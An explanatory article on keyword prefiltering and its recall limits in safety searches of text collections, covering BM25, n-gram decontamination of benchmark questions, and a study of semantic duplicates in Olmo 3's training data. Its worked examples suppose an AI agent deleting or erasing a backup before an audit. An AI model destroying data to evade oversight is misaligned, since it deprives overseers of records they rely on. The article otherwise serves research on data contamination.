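# Keyword prefiltering in safety searches of large text collections: what it misses and how to tell

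## How a keyword first stage works and why it limits everything after it

Keyword prefiltering searches a large collection of texts in two steps. A fast program compares words and keeps the documents that match, and a slower, more accurate method then examines only those. Search engines have worked like this for decades. Researchers studying the safety of AI language models have adopted the method because they also work with very large collections of text. They look for test questions that have leaked into a model's training data, trace a model's output back to the documents that shaped it, remove dangerous material before training, collect prompts for tests, and search archives of conversations for particular kinds of behaviour.

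The *first stage*, or prefilter, is the step that takes less compute or labor. The *second stage* takes more, and may be a trained classifier, a calculation on the model's internals, a language model acting as judge, or a person reading. The *discarded set* is all the documents that the first stage rejected or never returned. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and *precision* is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. A two-stage search tends to have better precision than recall because the second stage can remove false matches but can't recover documents the first stage missed.

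### The cost argument

Kahirov, Deshpande and Sundararaman (2026), in *CeQe*, timed both steps on seven standard test collections of 57,000 to 8.8 million documents. Ordinary search took 29 to 58 milliseconds per query to produce a list of candidates. The second stage used a cross-encoder, a model that takes the query and one document together and outputs a relevance score. Scoring the full list of candidates took 25 to 86 seconds, 485 to 2,051 times as long. The larger of the study's two cross-encoders took 409.6 milliseconds to score 128 passages on a data-centre graphics processor, or 3.2 milliseconds each. At that rate, scoring all 8.8 million documents in the biggest collection would take nearly eight hours per query. Designers therefore narrow the collection first, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives 50 to 1,000 as the usual number of documents that reach the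 slower models.

The first stage owes its speed to a data structure, the inverted index, which Van Gysel (2017), in *Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval*, compares to the subject index of a reference book. For every word, the index lists the documents that contain it. A search looks up the words of the query and merges their lists. A document on none of those lists costs nothing, because the program never touches it. (The saving and the loss thus have the same cause.)

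Cost is a weaker reason to use a keyword first stage when there are only a few questions to ask. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) ran a small language model over all 507,729 conversations in a chat archive and flagged 14,743 for errors by the assistant. They consider one or two such passes affordable but rule out a new pass for every query. A safety check that applies one fixed question to a collection of that size therefore has less need for a keyword stage than a search engine with thousands of users, though half a million conversations is small compared with the text used to train a large model.

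Tracing outputs to training data is expensive for a further reason, which takes a little calculus. A language model stores what it has learned in *parameters*, often billions of adjustable numbers. Its *loss* on a text, written $L$, measures how badly it predicts that text. The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla L$, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. If one such step, of size $\eta$, uses a training document $z$, the loss on some output $y$ changes by approximately

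$$\Delta L(y) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(y) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. A positive product means that training on $z$ makes $y$ more likely. Gradient-based tracing methods build on comparisons of this kind, and each comparison requires running the model forwards and backwards over a candidate document to get a list as long as the model has parameters. Nobody does that lightly for billions of documents, so a keyword search that picks a few hundred candidates is a tempting economy.

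### N-grams, blocklists and BM25

Keyword stages differ in how closely the text must match. The strictest common form is n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), so a 13-gram match means that 13 in a row are identical. Long runs rarely recur by accident, which makes a match good evidence of copying. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that no copying took place. For example, all thirteen 13-grams in a 25-word sentence include the middle word, so replacing that word in a copy leaves no 13-gram match.

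A blocklist is a cruder and looser filter that flags any document containing at least one term from a list. If the list includes "explosive", it flags an article about explosive growth in house prices but misses instructions for making explosives that mention only ingredients and temperatures. A classifier or a reader can dismiss the article at the second stage, but the instructions never reach that stage.

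BM25, the standard keyword ranking formula, gives every document a score and so allows a search to keep the best thousand, say, instead of everything that matches. For a query $q$ and a document $d$ the score is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{tf}{tf + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}\right)}$$

Here $t$ runs over the words of the query, $tf$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $\ell$ is the document's length and $\bar{\ell}$ the average length in the collection. The first factor is the *inverse document frequency*, which makes rare words count for more than common ones:

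$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

with $N$ the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ the number that contain the word. The second factor grows with repetition but never reaches 1, so a page that repeats a word fifty times gains little over one that uses it ten times. The constant $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, sets how quickly repetition stops paying. The constant $b$, usually between 0.5 and 0.8, sets how much the formula marks down long documents.

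Suppose an investigator searches a million short transcripts for "deleted backup". The word "deleted" occurs in 20,000 of them and "backup" in 5,000, so their inverse document frequencies are 3.89 and 5.29. With $k_1 = 1.5$ and documents of average length, one occurrence of a word makes the second factor $1/(1+1.5) = 0.4$. The table also includes an irrelevant document for comparison.

| Document | Words shared with the query | Score |
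|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the backup before the audit. | deleted, backup | 0.4 × (3.89 + 5.29) = 3.67 |
| The agent erased the duplicate before the audit. | none | 0 |
| The band hired a backup singer for Friday. | backup | 0.4 × 5.29 = 2.12 |

The sentence about the singer ranks above the sentence about the erased duplicate, which scores zero, like every other text that lacks both words. Adjusting $k_1$ and $b$ cannot help, because a word that does not occur has a $tf$ of zero and contributes zero whatever their values. Keeping more documents does not help much either, because at least 20,000 transcripts in this collection score above zero, and all of them come before the one that the investigator would have wanted to read.

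### The recall ceiling

Let $Y$ be the set of relevant documents, $C$ the documents that the first stage keeps, and $F$ the documents that the second stage finally reports. Since $F$ contains nothing from outside $C$,

$$\underbrace{\frac{|F \cap Y|}{|Y|}}_{\text{overall recall}} = \underbrace{\frac{|C \cap Y|}{|Y|}}_{\text{first-stage recall}} \times \underbrace{\frac{|F \cap Y|}{|C \cap Y|}}_{\text{second-stage recall on what was kept}}$$

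The last factor is at most 1, so the recall of the whole search cannot exceed that of the first stage. This limit is called the *recall ceiling*. *LUCid* (2026) derives it in one line for systems that search a user's past conversations, and *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) proves a version for product recommendation. The proof covers any second stage that only selects from or reorders what it receives. It does not cover a system that reads the results, rewrites its query and searches again, although each new search has its own ceiling.

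Suppose a collection contains 100 relevant documents. The first stage keeps 60 of them, and the second stage finds 57 of those 60. Testing the second stage in the ordinary way, on documents it received, gives a recall of 57 out of 60, or 95%. Recall across both stages is only 57%, because the first stage dropped 40 relevant documents that the test does not count. Checking the final results by hand does not reveal these omissions either, only wrong inclusions. To notice the gap, someone has to look in the discarded set, which by design nobody reviews, though there are ways to estimate the loss from samples.

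In this example, there is more to gain from improving the first stage than the second. A perfect second stage would add three documents to the 57, while raising first-stage recall from 60% to 80% would add 19, assuming the second stage still finds 95% of what it receives.

Some published tests are set up in a way that hides the ceiling. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* describes evaluations in which the experimenters place all the relevant items in the candidate list before the model ranks it. This fairly tests how well a model recognises relevant items, but it overestimates what a deployed search would find by the amount that the first stage loses.

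Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026), in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, measured the two factors separately in a search over 7,278 software tools that AI agents can call. They scored how often a correct tool ranked first, which is stricter than recall, but the two factors multiply in the same way. BM25 put about 55% of the correct tools in its first 15 candidates. When a correct tool was on that list, a language model ranked it first roughly 70% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a little under 39%, which matches the full pipeline's score. In 68% of the failures, BM25 had left the correct tool off the list, and replacing the language model with a much stronger one raised the score by only three percentage points.

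Higher first-stage recall does not guarantee a similar gain in final accuracy. In their results, replacing BM25 with a search that compares texts by meaning raised first-stage recall from 55% to 62.5%, but final accuracy rose by less than one point. The formula's second factor depends on which documents the first stage lets through, and the newly admitted ones may be hard for the second stage too.

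The clearest measurement of this limit comes from ordinary document retrieval. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking...* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) covers tip-of-the-tongue searches, in which someone half remembers a film, a landmark or a person and describes it without the name. The tests used 6.4 million documents and 622 queries, each with essentially one right answer. BM25 selected the top 1,000 documents for each query, and three further stages reordered them, each using more computation than the one before. The final stage used a language model with 72 billion parameters.

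On the queries as people had written them, BM25 got the right document into its top 1,000 only 49% of the time. Using a small language model to rewrite each query as a list of keywords raised this to 63%, or 392 of 622 queries. No later stage could recover the right document for the other 230, and the paper describes recall after that point as "mathematically capped". The final system placed the right document in its top ten for 283 queries, which is 45% of all 622 and 72% of the 392 that passed the first stage. Both percentages are correct, but a reader given only the second could overestimate how often the whole system finds the right document.

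The 63% figure doesn't show how keyword search performs in general, because organisers of such tests choose queries whose wording is vague or wrong. Even within this set, how much BM25 misses depends heavily on how the query is phrased. Among 100 hand-sorted queries, plain BM25 found the target for 4 of the 5 that named it fairly directly, and for 20 of the 54 that described what something looked like or what happened in it.

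### Vocabulary mismatch

People vary more in their choice of words than they expect. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied which words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. In the paper's simulations, a system that recognises only its designer's favourite word for each thing failed 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

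That result bears most directly on blocklists, where one person's choice of terms has to anticipate everybody else's. It overstates the problem for searches of long documents, because a page of several hundred words offers many chances of a match. Kuzi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leveraging Semantic and Lexical Matching to Improve the Recall of Document Retrieval* that a document that answers a query often has to contain the query's words, which is why keyword search usually achieves reasonable recall. Sometimes the queries are also written from the text they are meant to find, so they share much of its wording. In one of the test sets that Sorathiya and colleagues used, the queries were rewordings of the descriptions to be found, and BM25 alone ranked a correct entry first 88% of the time.

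But keyword searches can miss long documents too. Kuzi and colleagues give the example of a search for "weather related fatalities" in a news collection. One relevant article reported that a motorist was killed in a pile-up on an icy road, but it did not contain the word "fatality". Searches can also miss texts because technical and everyday vocabularies differ. In an example from Kahirov and colleagues, a search for "side effects" misses a text that mentions only "adverse reactions".

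Synonyms are the mildest case. Each sentence in the next table could matter to the investigator who searched for "deleted backup", but each has a BM25 score of zero.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The agent erased the duplicate before the audit. |
| Translation | L'agent a supprimé la sauvegarde avant l'audit. |
| Euphemism | The agent tidied up the storage ahead of the audit. |
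| Implication | The auditors asked for Monday's copy, and the agent had nothing to restore. |
| Same structure, other subject | The clerk shredded the carbon copies before the inspectors came. |

A list of synonyms would recover the paraphrase, and a dictionary would recover the translation. Euphemism is harder to catch because writers can change their wording once they know which terms a filter contains. Implication leaves no word to add to the list, since the sentence never mentions the act. The sentence about shredded papers is relevant only for some purposes, since an investigator of cover-ups would want it and an engineer looking for storage faults would not. Implication matters a good deal in checks for leaked test questions, because a training text can give away the solution to a question while sharing none of its phrasing (a *semantic duplicate*).

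The usual alternative to matching words is to match *embeddings*. An embedding is a vector, a list of typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers, that a trained model computes from a text. Training arranges the vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The common measure of similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

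$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common. An embedding search computes the vectors of all documents once, in advance. It then computes the vector of each query as it arrives and returns the documents whose vectors lie closest. "Erased the duplicate" and "deleted backup" share no words, but a good embedding model places them near each other. The price is some loss of sharpness. Kuzi and colleagues describe embeddings as smoothed representations, which makes an exact match and a loosely related passage hard to tell apart.

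Embedding search is still a first stage, so it also has a recall ceiling, and it performs poorly on texts of the last two kinds in the table. Tchuindjo and colleagues built a benchmark of such cases. One task is to find tweets that imply a certain stance on a war without stating it. Another is to find conversations in which an assistant breaks a formatting instruction several turns after receiving it and nobody points it out. A third is to start from a mathematics problem and find problems from other fields that can be solved with the same proof technique.

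*OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) reprints the benchmark's scores for the first and third of these tasks. Among 72,122 tweets, BM25's top 100 contained 0.2% of the relevant ones. A hundred tweets drawn at random would contain about 0.14%, so the keyword stage was barely better than chance at finding implied stances. In the smaller collection of 3,508 mathematics problems, BM25 found 8.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 2.9% for a random draw. The strongest embedding model in the comparison found 23% of the relevant tweets and 36% of the relevant problems, which is far better than BM25 but still misses most of them.

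These scores are at the low end of the range for keyword search, because a language model wrote the queries for both tasks under instructions to avoid the documents' distinctive vocabulary. That removes much of the word overlap that BM25 measures. In these tasks, finding the relevant documents was much harder than recognising them. When the experimenters added the missing relevant documents to the candidate list and had the language model GPT-5.2 rank it, the top 100 contained 75% of the relevant tweets and 79% of the relevant problems.

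## Checking training data for copies of test questions

Developers use *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions with known answers, to measure what a language model can do. If some of those questions were in the training data, which is called *contamination*, the model may have learned the answers, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Contamination matters for safety because developers and policymakers use benchmark scores to judge how capable a model is and where it may be deployed. Many developers therefore search their training data for test questions and delete what they find, which they call *decontamination*.

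Keyword matching seems well suited to finding copied test questions, because a copy shares nearly all its words with the original. But it can miss training data that reveals a question without copying it.

### The steps of a check

A check begins by normalising the text, so that trivial differences in formatting don't hide a copy. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training set, gives a typical procedure. The program converts every character to a standard Unicode form, puts everything in lower case, splits the text into tokens and drops common English words such as "the" and "of". Dropping those words lets a copy match even if someone has changed "in the" to "at a". But it also means the two texts have to agree over a longer stretch, because thirteen content words in a row can span twenty or more words of the original.

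The program then cuts each test question into overlapping n-grams. A question of $w$ words yields $w-n+1$ n-grams. A contamination check indexes the test questions, which are few enough to fit in memory, whereas a search engine indexes the large collection. The check reads through the collection once and looks up each n-gram it finds there. Nearly every lookup fails immediately, which keeps the check practical on very large collections.

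Some n-gram matches are not useful evidence that a document contains a copied test question. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists 13-grams that are common in multiple-choice tests, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", and its pipeline is designed to avoid deleting a document for containing one. *MixtureVitae* similarly filters out exam instructions. It also drops every 13-gram that occurs in both the training and test portions of the benchmark, on the reasoning that only text unique to the test portion can reveal a leak.

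The next step is to score each test question. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) identifies three methods that developers use. Binary overlap flags a question if at least one n-gram matches. Jaccard overlap is the share of the question's n-grams that match. Token overlap is the share of the question's tokens that lie inside at least one matching n-gram. The methods can give very different results for the same text, as an example below will show.

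Anything other than binary overlap needs a threshold, and nobody has found a principled one. *DataComp-LM* (2024) warns that a threshold of 20% token overlap might flag many innocent texts, while 80% might be too high to catch every real leak. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, use both numbers. They cut each test question into strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and compute

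$$\eta=\frac{\text{number of the question's strings that occur in the training data}}{\text{number of strings in the question}}$$

They call a question clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

One way to choose among scores and thresholds is to check whether models have an advantage on the questions they flag. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) does this for four n-gram scores across 13 benchmarks and seven models. If models have no advantage on the flagged questions, the score is probably picking out harmless overlap. But the method treats unflagged questions as the clean comparison group, so if the training data contains reworded versions of some of them, the advantage will look smaller than it is.

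The last step is removal. Some teams delete the matching training document. Others leave the data alone and report which test questions it contains.

### What developers have chosen

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveys the decontamination methods that developers disclosed for nine model releases, from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Every method the developers name compares strings of text, with n-gram lengths from 10 to 20. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for meaning, and it doesn't describe the method. According to the survey, newer releases either leave out decontamination or refer to older reports. The table lists some of these choices with others from individual technical reports.

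| Model | What has to match |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | a 13-gram |
| GPT-4 | a string of 50 characters |
| DeepSeek-R1 | a 10-gram |
| Phi-4 | a 13-gram, or a large enough share of 7-grams |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | the exact text, a substring or a 20-gram |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | enough n-grams, weighted by rarity |
| Olmo 3, post-training | at least half of the question's 8-grams |

Olmo 3 appears twice because its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI, used different checks at different points. Mid-training is a short stage on selected high-quality data that follows the main training run. Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. For mid-training the institute wrote a tool called decon, which is more forgiving than a plain n-gram rule. It samples the n-grams of a training document at regular intervals. When one of them also occurs in a test question, the program moves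 outwards in both directions and keeps counting matches, and it gives up on that question only after eleven misses. It then computes

$$O=\frac{\sum_{x\in T\cap E}\text{IDF}(x)}{\sum_{x\in E}\text{IDF}(x)}$$

where $E$ is the set of n-grams in the test question and $T$ the set in the training passage. As in BM25, rare items count for more. If a test item consists of a question, an answer and a passage to read, the question normally contributes 70% of the score, the answer 20% and the passage 10%.

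This tolerance lets decon recognise a lightly edited copy that a 13-gram rule would miss. But decon must first find a matching n-gram, so it is also a two-stage search and misses any copy in which it finds no such match.

*FLUX* (2026), which describes another open training set, reports that Decon marked 243 of about 62 million documents for removal. The paper calls this rate negligible relative to the size of the corpus, but almost any leak would look negligible by that measure, because benchmarks are tiny compared with training sets. The number of test questions that those documents matched, 517, is more informative. Both figures include only exact and near-exact matches.

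A check for copied test questions can avoid being limited to what a keyword search finds. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that first looks for exact copies and for test questions with more than half of their tokens in a matching passage. The check then searches the whole post-training set again by embedding, regardless of what the first search found. This is much easier than searching pretraining data because post-training sets are small.

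Other teams still prefer strict matching. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers automatically delete a training example in ordinary mathematical prose only if it contains the complete statement of a test problem, and a person reviews approximate matches. This keeps false alarms from removing useful training data. The rule may still miss copies, depending on which approximate matches reach the reviewers and how they judge them.

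### A worked example

A test question of 60 words contains 48 13-grams and 53 8-grams. If someone posts it on a web page with every tenth word replaced by a synonym, the six unchanged stretches are each nine words long. None is long enough to contain a 13-gram, but each contains two of the original 8-grams, twelve in all.

| Version of the question | Words changed | 13-grams left | 8-grams left | Token overlap (8-grams) |
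|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 48 | 53 | 100% |
| Every tenth word replaced | 6 | 0 | 12 | 90% |
| Every eighth word replaced | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Translation | all | 0 | 0 | 0% |

For the second row, the result depends on the rule. A binary 8-gram rule catches the copy, and a rule that requires half of the tokens to match catches it easily. A 13-gram rule misses it. So does a rule that requires half of the 8-grams to match, like the one for Olmo 3's post-training data, because only 12 of the 53 match (23%). The 50-character rule may or may not catch it, because nine English words with their spaces come to roughly 50 characters.

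Changing seven evenly spaced words instead of six hides the copy from every 8-gram rule. Translation also hides it, except for any names, numbers or program code that carry over unchanged.

### What word matching does find

Still, plenty of contamination is verbatim. Xu and colleagues built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks. Twelve of the benchmarks had a non-trivial number of matches. In a large majority of the contaminated cases, the correct answer appeared with the question. Training on such a page exposes a model to the whole test item, and a search for identical strings finds these copies quickly and reliably.

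The highest rate in the study, about 40%, needs some care. It belongs to SQuAD, a benchmark that asks questions about short passages. For benchmarks of this kind, Xu and colleagues looked up the passage and not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which any large web crawl will contain, so a match shows that a model could have read the passage before. It doesn't show that the model has seen the questions. (Decon gives passages little weight for the same reason.)

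When Olmo 3's developers ran decon on their mid-training data, they found complete validation and test sets in collections that other groups had published, often with the benchmark's fields inserted into a template. They removed more than 60,000 training examples for DROP, a reading benchmark. They then trained one model on the cleaned data and one on the original data. Some scores were substantially lower with the cleaned data, and others hardly changed. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the cleaned data did better on it, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test and learning them did more harm than good. A match therefore proves that a question was in the data, but measuring its effect on the score requires a separate experiment.

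### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Interest in rephrased test questions goes back to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, published in 2023 by Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues. Spiesberger and colleagues credit that work with showing that rephrased test questions exist in training data, that standard filters miss them, and that training on them raises a model's score on the original questions. Yang's group used models of up to 13 billion parameters and benchmarks including GSM8K and MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

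Spiesberger and colleagues searched a larger body of text and also tested whether duplicates of some questions help a model answer other questions from the same benchmark. They chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining and mid-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

They count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. It may pose the same task in other words, or a harder task that includes the tested one. Here are three of their pairs, all for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises:

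| Test question | Training text |
|---|---|
| Find the volume of a sphere. | A function in another programming language that computes it |
| Decide whether two lists share an element. | An exercise that asks for all the elements two lists share |
| Find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. | An exercise that asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers |

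The stories in the last pair differ completely, but replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second.

Spiesberger and colleagues first computed embeddings for the whole sample, which took about two days on eight graphics processors, and ranked the training texts by cosine similarity to each test question. From the top 0.1%, they took 100 candidates in each of five data sets, up to 500 per question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared each candidate with the test question and classified the relationship. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

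Every question in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Easier problems were more likely to have one. The CodeForces figure depends heavily on how far down the ranking one looks, since only 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate in first place. The proportion was still growing as the researchers checked more candidates, so a deeper search would probably find more.

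To measure the first judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training text posed a broader task that contained the tested one, it missed more, 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category. The researchers regard their prevalence figures as lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly accepted and the search covered only the top 0.1%.

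Relying on the judges' verdicts is safe for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, so a few false alarms change little. It is less safe for CodeForces, where the judge had up to 234,000 candidate pairs to assess and the search confirmed 1,150 duplicates, about one in 200. If the judges wrongly accepted only one non-duplicate in 400, about half of the confirmed pairs would be mistakes. The hand-labelled sample contains 23 CodeForces problems in each category, too few to rule out an error rate that low. The second judge makes that many mistakes less likely, but the published error rates describe only the first judge.

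The data for the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. Olmo 3's developers report a score on that benchmark, and they had run an 8-gram check on their post-training data. Long verbatim copies are the easiest for such a check to find, so the developers presumably made a mistake in applying it. They have since corrected the data.

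### How much the published filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
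| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Near-duplicate detection plus 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Comparison of code structure | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removes more than 6.52% of the pairs. Together, the methods remove 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs (125 of 1,150), so they catch somewhat different pairs. The row for code embeddings shows that comparing vectors instead of words doesn't help if the threshold is too strict.

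These percentages need adjusting before anyone applies them to keyword filters in general, partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered some of the data. They had removed matches for the benchmarks in their evaluation suite from the mid-training and post-training data, but not from the main pretraining data. That suite includes MBPP, so the easy MBPP matches were already missing from much of the data, and the low percentages partly measure what a second filter finds after a first. CodeForces gives a fairer test because it does not appear in the developers' published list of tests for the finished chat models.

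The other adjustment concerns the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort the confirmed pairs by form, using all 1,150 for CodeForces and a sample of 1,200 for MBPP.

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
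| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

If a leak means only the same question appearing again, perhaps reworded or translated, then only the first four rows count. They make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Under this narrower definition, CodeForces has about 312 duplicates. The combined filters removed 125 pairs, so they caught at most 40% of these duplicates. That is well above the 11% under the broader definition, but it still leaves most of the duplicates in the data. For MBPP the definition hardly matters, because the filters caught almost nothing in any row.

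The broad definition also makes the figure of 100% for MBPP less surprising. Its questions are exercises for beginners, such as sorting a dictionary or reversing the vowels in a word. Any large collection of code will contain solutions to them, and a person who learned to program would have met most of them too. Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. MBPP can still test whether a model can write simple functions, but not whether it can reason about new problems, because it contains none.

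The search had gaps with the opposite effect. Embedding searches tend to miss pairs of problems that share a method but not a subject, and adding those pairs would probably lower the share that keyword filters catch.

### What such duplicates do to scores

Finding duplicates in the training data doesn't show whether they matter. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples). They randomly split each benchmark in half, trained on duplicates of one half, and tested on both halves. They also tested each finetuned model on a *control benchmark* from a related field to see whether its reasoning or coding had improved generally. A language model wrote the semantic duplicates, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions.

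The third benchmark, besides ZebraLogic and MBPP, was the murder-mystery part of MuSR, in which the model reads a long story and picks the killer from two suspects. The researchers had the logic tree behind each story, so they could generate a new story from the same clues. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The seen half has duplicates in the finetuning data.

| Benchmark | Finetuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
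|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | puzzles reordered, renamed and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
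| MBPP | nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on rewritten stories raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much as training on the originals, and the gain was just as large on stories that did not appear in the training data in any form. On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly helped with the questions they copied, while semantic duplicates gave smaller gains on the seen half and larger ones on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates did not inflate scores on ZebraLogic, where paraphrases made almost no difference and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by more than eight points.

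Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning that the model improves on the benchmark as a whole but not on related tasks. As they acknowledge, the evidence that it doesn't improve on related tasks is thin. The control for MuSR was another set of detective stories, TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scores 28% when guessing would give 24%. A model that can barely do a task may show no gain on it even if its reasoning has improved. The control for ZebraLogic is a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

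MBPP has the best-matched control, HumanEval, which also tests short Python functions. The gain did carry over there. HumanEval accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger increase than on MBPP, possibly because the semantic duplicates were better training material. The prompt that produced them asked for a comment explaining every line of code and for a different approach from earlier solutions. Some of the improvement on MBPP may therefore be a real improvement in coding ability.

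The MuSR result raises a separate problem for contamination checks. If duplicates of half the stories help equally with the other half, then the model is learning how this kind of story works rather than who committed the crime in a particular story. New murder mysteries that match no test question might teach it the same thing, and a filter that compares training texts with individual test questions, by wording or by meaning, would miss them. The comparison with "similar texts" doesn't settle whether such mysteries help, because Olmo 3's data contains nothing resembling a MuSR story, so even the closest texts were not very close.

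Part of the MuSR gain also came from the worked solutions. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied them, accuracy reached about 82% instead of 86 or 87%.

### Duplicates at realistic rates

In those experiments, the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. A second set of experiments mixed duplicates into ordinary training data at a rate taken from the search. For MBPP, 40% of the candidates in the top 0.1% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. To match that rate, the researchers wrote four versions of each of 125 MuSR stories and mixed these 500 texts with 9,500 ordinary post-training examples. They trained three base models on the mixture and on a clean set of the same size.

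The next table gives accuracy on the 125 stories without duplicates. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Model | Clean, epoch 5 | With duplicates, epoch 5 | Clean, epoch 10 | With duplicates, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56.4% | 69.0% | 63.3% | 74.7% |

After ten epochs, the rewritten duplicates raised all three models' scores by 10 to 11 points. Exact copies of these stories helped the two Qwen models about as much but gave Olmo 3 essentially no improvement. A developer who removed only exact copies could therefore still see the full increase from the rewritten ones.

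The realism of the set-up is debatable. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are very often duplicated, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR stories in Olmo 3's data. Duplicating 125 stories at once also makes murder mysteries 5% of the training set. Training ran for ten epochs, while Olmo 3's developers used only two for this stage. For Olmo 3, the duplicates had no effect at epoch 5, and more than half of the final gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell back almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The two Qwen models are better evidence because the gap was already statistically significant at epoch 5 in both.

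### Translated and machine-rewritten questions

Translations make up only 1.0% of the MBPP duplicates and 1.6% of the CodeForces duplicates. One is a Chinese snippet that sorts a dictionary by value, matching an MBPP question in English. These shares reflect how Olmo 3's data was filtered more than how common translated test questions are in general. Its developers kept only web pages that a language filter classified as English, and they removed post-training responses with more than a small proportion of Chinese characters. The training data of a multilingual model could contain far more translated questions, and an n-gram check in English would not find them.

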